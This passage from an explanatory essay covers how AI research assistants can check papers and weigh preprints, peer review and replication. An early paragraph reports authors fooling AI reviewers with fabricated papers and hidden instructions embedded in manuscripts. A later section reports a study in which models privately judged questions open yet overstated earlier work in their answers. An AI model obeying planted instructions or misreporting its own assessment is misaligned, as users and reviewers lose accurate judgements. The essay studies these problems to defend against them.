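A model can also give the same paper different scores on different runs. In *56.5% Score Drift*, Voss (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of papers. The headline misstates this figure, which is the share of papers whose scores did not drift.

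Requiring ten identical scores is also strict. If each run independently gave a paper's usual score 94.5% of the time, all ten would match for about 56.5% of papers. A single score from this model may therefore be fairly stable, though the less consistent models will do worse. Repeating a review shows an assistant which criticisms come up every time, but a model can also make the same mistake in every run.

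Authors can exploit an AI reviewer's habits. Ananya's 2026 Science News article is headlined *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in the worst set-up tested. In another, changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content shifted the scores. A paper can also contain hidden instructions, which ICML's organisers used to catch reviewers who relied on AI.

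An assistant should treat everything in a paper as material to examine, never as instructions to follow. Narrow checks, such as redoing a sum or running a program, are also a safer basis for judgement than an overall score, because confident prose may raise the score but can't change the results of those checks.

### What an assistant can check today

| Check | How the assistant does it | What remains open |
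|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recalculates totals, percentages and averages | Whether the original numbers are genuine |
| Statistics | Recalculates p-values and compares the analysis with any registered plan | Analyses that the authors ran and did not report |
| Code | Runs it, changes the settings and looks for test questions in the training data | Experiments that need private models or too much computing power |
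| Citations | Opens each source and compares it with the sentence that cites it | Whether the source is right |

Some of these checks need only a few numbers. If 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. If a paper reports a t-value of 1.70 with 38 degrees of freedom, the usual two-sided p-value is about 0.10, so "p = 0.03" must be wrong. The cause may be a typing error, so an assistant should report the contradiction without guessing at the motive.

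Rerunning calculations takes more work but can reveal much more. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which an AI agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them. Some of these concerns may not be errors, because the agent may have misread the method or lacked a setting that the authors used. An assistant should show its calculation so that the user or the authors can check whether a concern is an error.

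Any assistant can check a paper's citations if it can open the cited pages. It should also check the citations in its own answer, since the research agents that Onweller's team tested often cited pages that did not support their claims.

Reading a paper cannot establish that the researchers really collected their data, as the MIT materials study showed. An invented dataset can have correct averages, valid p-values and working code. Records of how the work was done help somewhat. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an audit by Luo and colleagues of research by two AI systems, in which half the cases had hidden faults in their methods. Auditors who had only the manuscript classified 53.7% of cases correctly, when guessing would get about 50%. Auditors who also had records of the systems' work got 81.5% right. If auditors were equally accurate on sound and faulty cases, a sound case was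 about 1.2 times as likely as a faulty one to get a favourable verdict without the records, and 4.4 times as likely with them.

An assistant should look for code, logs and raw outputs before it judges an experiment, and tell the user if it finds none. A dishonest author can invent these records too, so they don't replace confirmation from outside the team.

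## How to weigh a source and report its standing

Even an assistant that can run code and open every citation will often have only part of a text, a few minutes and no access to the data. It needs a policy on how much weight to give the venue when its own checks don't settle a claim. It could cite only refereed work, ignore the venue, or use the venue as a first estimate of reliability and replace that estimate when it finds better evidence.

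### The case for each policy

Citing only refereed work makes most sense when an assistant can't judge the content itself. At least one person outside the project has read a refereed paper, and getting a fake study into a journal usually takes more effort than posting one online. A user can also check whether an assistant followed this rule much more easily than whether it weighed ten considerations well. Waiting for review often does little harm. For example, a student writing a general essay on AI safety can manage without last month's preprints. But the policy fails when important work is never refereed, and it doesn't protect against refereed articles that are wrong.

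The philosopher and open-access campaigner Peter Suber argues for ignoring the venue, in a passage quoted by the education blogger Downes. Suber notes that scholars in the humanities commonly cite unpublished letters and manuscripts, and advises: "Cite your best sources, or your actual sources, and let readers judge". Assistants have a further reason to follow this advice, because language models favour some venues even when the content is the same. But Suber's advice is meant for scholars, who can look up a source and judge it, whereas most people who use an assistant never open the link. Downes adds that citing a preprint is a kind of unofficial peer review. That is true only if the person citing it has read it critically.

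An assistant that uses the venue as a starting estimate favours refereed work when it has seen only the abstract, but gives the venue little or no weight once it has checked a proof or found a replication. This approach uses more of the available evidence than either simpler rule, but it requires judgement, so two assistants may reach different answers, and a careless one may stop at the starting estimate.

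The policies would have handled the earlier cases differently:

| Case | Refereed work only | Ignore the venue | Venue as a starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, March 2025 | Leaves it out until a conference accepts it | Reports it because the controls are good | Reports it, and adds that it is unrefereed and no other team has repeated it |
| titotal's critique of AI 2027 | Leaves out both the forecast and the critique | Checks the equation and accepts the point | Does the same, since the check settles the point |
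| Bixonimania, if the assistant sees only abstracts | Leaves out the preprints but trusts the Cureus article | May repeat the claim | Calls the condition unconfirmed and looks for reports from other clinics |
| MIT materials study, December 2024 | Leaves it out | Repeats the 44%, as the text has no obvious fault | Reports it with a warning that the data are private and the result unconfirmed |
| Dexamethasone, June 2020 | Waits for the journal version | Reports the result | Reports it, since well over a hundred hospitals took part |
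| Surgisphere's data in The Lancet | Accepts the result | Accepts it, unless it notices the impossible death count | Gives some credit for the review, but notes that only the company holds the records |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Leaves it out | Accepts the theorem after checking the Lean statement | Does the same |

Citing only refereed work gives the best result for the MIT study, but partly by luck, because Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to a leading journal that might have accepted it. An assistant using the starting estimate would have repeated the 44% figure, but the user would have known that it rested on one student's word.

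Using the venue as a starting estimate of a source's reliability is the best policy for an assistant that checks the content when it can. This works as well as ignoring the venue when a check is possible, and better when it isn't. An assistant that skips the checks is safer citing only peer-reviewed work, at least in medicine, where most sound studies reach a journal.

### How much acceptance and replication add

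Suppose the starting estimate is that a new claim has a 40% chance of being true, or odds of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Suppose also that a conference accepts a paper with probability 0.35 if its claim is true and 0.20 if it is false. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. If an independent team that repeats the study succeeds with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, a successful replication has a likelihood ratio of 8. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real values for AI safety research.

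| What the assistant knows | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 0.67 | 40% |
| A conference accepted the paper, and nobody has tried to repeat the study | 0.67 × 1.75 = 1.17 | 54% |
| The paper is a preprint, and another team has repeated the study successfully | 0.67 × 8 = 5.33 | 84% |
| A conference accepted the paper, but another team failed to repeat the study | 1.17 × 0.2/0.9 = 0.26 | 21% |

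An assistant that cites only refereed work would use the claim at 54% and leave out the one at 84%. If it ignored the venue instead, it would put the accepted paper at 40%, because it would miss the modest information that acceptance provides.

When a conference has accepted a paper and another team has replicated it, the assistant should multiply both ratios only if the referees' decision provides evidence about the claim that the replication doesn't. In that case, the odds are 0.67 × 1.75 × 8 = 9.33, or a probability of 90%.

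Suppose instead that the referees knew how the replication had turned out and went by nothing else. They accept 39.3% of papers with a successful replication and 17.9% of those with a failed one. Their overall acceptance rates are then the same as before:

- For true claims, 0.8 × 0.393 + 0.2 × 0.179 = 0.35.
- For false claims, 0.1 × 0.393 + 0.9 × 0.179 = 0.20.

Acceptance on its own therefore still has a ratio of 1.75. But among papers with a successful replication, these referees accept true and false claims at the same rate, so acceptance adds nothing once the assistant knows about the replication. Out of 1,000 claims, 320 true ones and 60 false ones replicate, so 84% of the replicated claims are true. The referees accept 126 of those true claims and 24 of the false ones, so 84% of the accepted claims are true as well.

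Real referees usually fall between these extremes. One of Nature's referees took the follow-up work on emergent misalignment into account, so an assistant that gave full weight to both OpenAI's replication and Nature's acceptance would count some of the same evidence twice.

A claim's starting probability also matters. If a claim is surprising enough to start at 10%, acceptance raises it only to 16% and one successful replication to 47%. A second independent replication raises it to 88%. An assistant should therefore require more support before it states a startling result as fact, wherever the result appeared.

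### Six steps in order

All the steps below except the last are ordered by how directly the evidence bears on a claim, starting with the most direct. The last step applies to every source the assistant means to cite.

1. **Identify the type of claim.** A theorem, an experiment, a forecast and a company's account of its own conduct call for different checks. One page can contain several types. *AI 2027*, for example, came with code that anyone could run, but also with guesses about the future that nobody could verify at the time. The assistant should also ask how surprising the claim is, because this sets the starting probability.
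2. **Check the claim directly.** The assistant reads the whole text, redoes the sums, runs the code if it can and opens the sources that the argument depends on. If this settles the claim, the assistant can go straight to the last step.
3. **Look for independent support.** It should count teams and datasets instead of documents, and note what each replication changed, such as the training data in the studies of emergent misalignment.
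4. **Consider the author's record and interests.** These matter for whatever the assistant still has to take on trust, such as whether an experiment took place. A record of corrected mistakes is more useful than a famous employer. If a company would gain from a conclusion, the assistant should look for an outsider who has examined the evidence.
5. **Use the venue for what remains.** The assistant should ask what this particular venue checks for this type of work. If the reviews are public, it can take the referees' objections back to the second step and test them against the paper.
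6. **Check the current status.** A correction, a retraction, a newer version or an unanswered comment can affect the paper and also the replications that support it. A retraction lookup takes seconds, so it makes sense to do one at the start too, before spending time on a long article.

The third step has to work differently for conceptual arguments, which make up much of the Alignment Forum, because nobody can replicate an argument. The assistant can instead check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, find the best reply, and report both.

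The number of steps worth taking depends on what the user will do with the answer. For a passing mention in an overview, the assistant may only need to check the text and its status. If the user is deciding whether to take a drug or deploy a model, it should take all six steps. It should then name the facts that changed its estimate, such as a successful replication by another company. It shouldn't tell the user that a claim is "84% likely", because that figure depends on invented inputs.

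### Correct judgements that get lost in the answer

An assistant can judge the evidence correctly and still describe it badly. Zyskind (2026) showed this in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, a November preprint about a related task, telling researchers whether anyone has already studied their question. The main test used 40 questions from highly rated papers that the Conference on Language Modeling had just accepted. The papers came out after the models were trained, and the models could not find them when they searched. As far as referees and searches could tell, all 40 questions had been open until these papers appeared.

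Each of six leading models dealt with every question twice, in separate sessions. In one, it answered an ordinary request from someone about to start a project. In the other, it used the same papers to give a yes-or-no judgement on whether anyone had studied the question. Two AI models then classified the ordinary answers. An answer counted as hedged if it called the question partly studied, left the matter unclear, or called the question open but described earlier work as having done most of it. The reporting gap is

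share of questions judged unstudied − share of ordinary answers that plainly call the question open

| Model | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |

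GPT-6 Sol was asked whether a model can predict, from a handful of someone's past decisions, what personal information they will share. Its ordinary answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." Its separate judgement was that nobody had studied the question, with a 30% chance that an earlier study existed. The paper it had cited covered other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history.

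Such overstatements were common. In 43 cases, the models described a cited paper as almost completely answering a question, and an independent check found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong. When the models later checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 descriptions. The paper closest to the question seems to cause much of the problem. In another set of open questions, replacing only that paper with one on the same general topic reduced the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%.

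When a published paper answered the question and was available to the model, the model plainly reported this in 88–100% of cases. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger reporting gaps, so users can't simply wait for better models to close these gaps.

To fix this, Zyskind has a program build the answer from separate checks in a fixed format. The answer first gives the model's yes-or-no judgement, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, then lists the other papers as related work. This raised the share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open from 8% to 95%. When all six models received the same papers, the average share rose from 52% to 92%.

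Much of this gain is built in, because the program copies the model's judgement into the answer. If the judgement is wrong, the answer will be clearly stated but still wrong. With the shared papers, Opus judged only 85% of the questions to be unstudied, and the same share of its rebuilt answers called them open. But the fixed form does help. When the models wrote the answer themselves and just had to put their judgement first, the average rose only from 52% to 63%, because later sentences about earlier work still made the question sound partly answered.

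The separate checks also need the full texts. In a test on 30 questions that researchers had already studied, Astra kept the paper with the answer in 73% of cases when it checked abstracts and in every case when it checked full texts.

The study has clear limits. Most of its questions concern machine learning, and AI models classified the answers. Two models agreed on 87% of the answers they labelled, and a third settled their disagreements. The study also tests statements about whether research exists, not about how far to trust it. Still, an assistant could easily make the same mistake with a source's standing. It may identify a result as unreplicated and then write three paragraphs that treat it as established. A fixed opening sentence about the evidence, written from separate checks, would be easy to try.

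### What readers make of the word "preprint"

A label helps only if readers notice and understand it. In *Students' Perceptions of Preprints Discovered in Google*, Cataldo, Faniel and colleagues showed simulated search results to 116 students, from high school to graduate school, and most did not recognise the preprints as preprints. Signs of peer review affected how credible the students found a source, but had little or no effect on whether they thought it helpful or would cite it. If an assistant writes only "preprint", many readers will not know what that means, but they need no special knowledge to understand "other researchers have not yet reviewed this paper".

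An experiment by Chelsea Ratcliff and colleagues suggests that such a sentence need not make readers distrust the answer. Price (2025) reports in *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* that American adults read a news story that called a piece of COVID-19 research either a "preprint", with more or less explanation, or simply a "study". Overall, the disclosure did not change how credible they found the story or the scientists. Among readers who noticed it, both the brief and the fuller version raised credibility. But when the disclosure made Republicans see the science as uncertain, their trust fell.

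The positive result is less secure than the overall one. Ratcliff's team randomized who saw the disclosure but not who noticed it, and readers who noticed it may differ from others in ways that affect their trust. The experiment also measured how credible people found the reporting and the scientists, not whether they believed the finding itself to the right degree. Still, the experiment weakens the excuse that an assistant must hide a paper's status to keep its readers' trust.

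Too much hedging can also mislead. Zyskind had other AI models read the answers and advise on whether to pursue the project. When an answer didn't say the question was open, they recommended explaining how the project differed from earlier work in 84% of cases, compared with 23% when it clearly did. They almost never advised dropping the project. With the corrected answers, one pair of AI readers recommended this explanation about as often as before, while the other pair did so much less often. Nobody has tested how human researchers react.

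### One finding, reported in three ways

Zyskind's own result can serve as an example. Suppose a user asks whether AI models are reliable guides to what is new in research.

A snobbish assistant might write, "A non-peer-reviewed preprint suggests that chatbots may sometimes be unclear about new research, but no published study has confirmed this." Every word may be accurate, but the user doesn't learn what the test was or how large the effect was. The assistant's only reason for doubt is where the work appeared, although the preprint describes its methods in detail and contains more relevant reasons to be cautious.

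A credulous assistant might write, "Research shows that AI models hide the truth about new research in 92% of their answers, but a simple fix solves the problem." The 92% is Astra's figure, the worst of the six. "Hide" implies an intention that the study did not test for. The fix depends on the model judging correctly.

A good answer could read: "In a November 2026 preprint, a researcher at the University of Miami tested six AI models on 40 unresolved research questions. GPT-6 Astra labelled 98% of them as unresolved when asked for a yes or no, but stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The gap was smaller for the other five models. Other AI models classified the answers, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed."

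This version has two caveats. The first is more useful because it concerns the method. An assistant that had searched for replications could add what it found. It could drop the sentence about review once another team had repeated the test, because the replication would be better evidence.

### Wikipedia's rules on experts and preprints

Wikipedia's verifiability policy covers similar decisions. It treats peer-reviewed publications as usually the most reliable sources in science, and largely excludes blogs, forum posts and other self-published material. It makes an exception for established experts whose work in the field has already appeared in reliable, independent publications, but editors should still be cautious, because someone else will probably have published the information if it is worth including. Editors may never use self-published sources, even those by experts, for claims about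 living people other than the author. The policy also classes predatory journals, which lack proper quality control, as questionable sources.

Wikipedia's non-binding information page on citing preprints, *When can you cite a preprint invoking expert SPS?* (SPS means self-published source), says editors can cite an expert's preprint for routine facts, such as where a physicist works or that small black holes are a candidate for dark matter. They should wait for peer review before citing it for its own new result. Until then, they may at most write that a team "claims to have determined" a value, which attributes the result without endorsing it.

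An assistant can distinguish routine claims from new ones, since a preprint's background section and its main result need different amounts of support. Attributing findings to their source is also a good habit, though "reports" is a better verb than "claims" because many readers will take "claims" as a hint of doubt.

The advice to wait suits an encyclopedia better than an assistant. Wikipedia's editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that no source states, so they depend on others to evaluate new work, and they can leave a topic out until that happens. An assistant can test titotal's equation itself, and its user wants an answer today. Under Wikipedia's rules, the critique of AI 2027 would not count as an expert source, because its pseudonymous author claims no expertise in AI.

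For company pages, the policy comes close to having editors weigh each claim separately. It classes company websites as self-published, and editors may use them for information about the company itself if the material is neither unduly self-serving nor exceptional. Anthropic's description of which tests it ran would probably qualify, but its conclusion that its models pose little risk would not.

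Under the policy, editors should be extra careful with reports that someone has made a statement against an interest they used to defend. This warning seems to conflict with treating admissions against interest as strong evidence, but it addresses the risk that the report is false or distorted. That risk is mostly gone once an assistant has found the admission on the company's own site.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy also requires several high-quality sources for any exceptional claim. This fits the calculation above, where it took two independent replications to raise a claim from 10% to 88%. The rule works only if the sources are independent.

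### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI companies also publish rules for their models that deal more with honesty and confidence than with where a source was published. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and it may disagree with experts when it has good reason to. The constitution also condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and lists excessive caveats as one way of being unhelpful.

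These principles count against dismissing a replicated preprint, which conveys too little confidence, and against repeating an unchecked headline number, which conveys too much. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be suitably sceptical of content from "low-quality or unreliable websites" but leaves it to decide which websites those are. A model that had learned to associate reliability with journals could follow this instruction and still skip every forum post. According to the constitution, Anthropic may provide more specific guidelines on weighing search results of differing reliability. The company may also use some of its guidelines in training without publishing them widely, so users may not be able to see how Claude should apply the principle.

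OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the Spec is a "chain of command", which determines whose instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. The rules also have ranks. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the early 2025 version put avoiding factual errors at user level but expressing uncertainty at guideline level. Guidelines come last in the order of authority that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave in September 2025. If expressing uncertainty still has that rank, a developer who wants short, confident answers could override it, and the assistant might omit the warning that nobody has replicated a result.

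In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The clarification matters when a user asks how to treat bixonimania, because the question rests on a false premise. The new section matters when an assistant has read only a paper's abstract, which the user should know.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic warns on the web page for *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to it. In Zyskind's results, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 judged 92% of the questions to be unstudied but plainly said so in 35% of its answers. The models often admitted that a question was open and then overstated what earlier papers had done, so this may not be epistemic cowardice. Having a model check each cited paper separately usually corrected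 the overstatement, whereas telling it to be braver would not.
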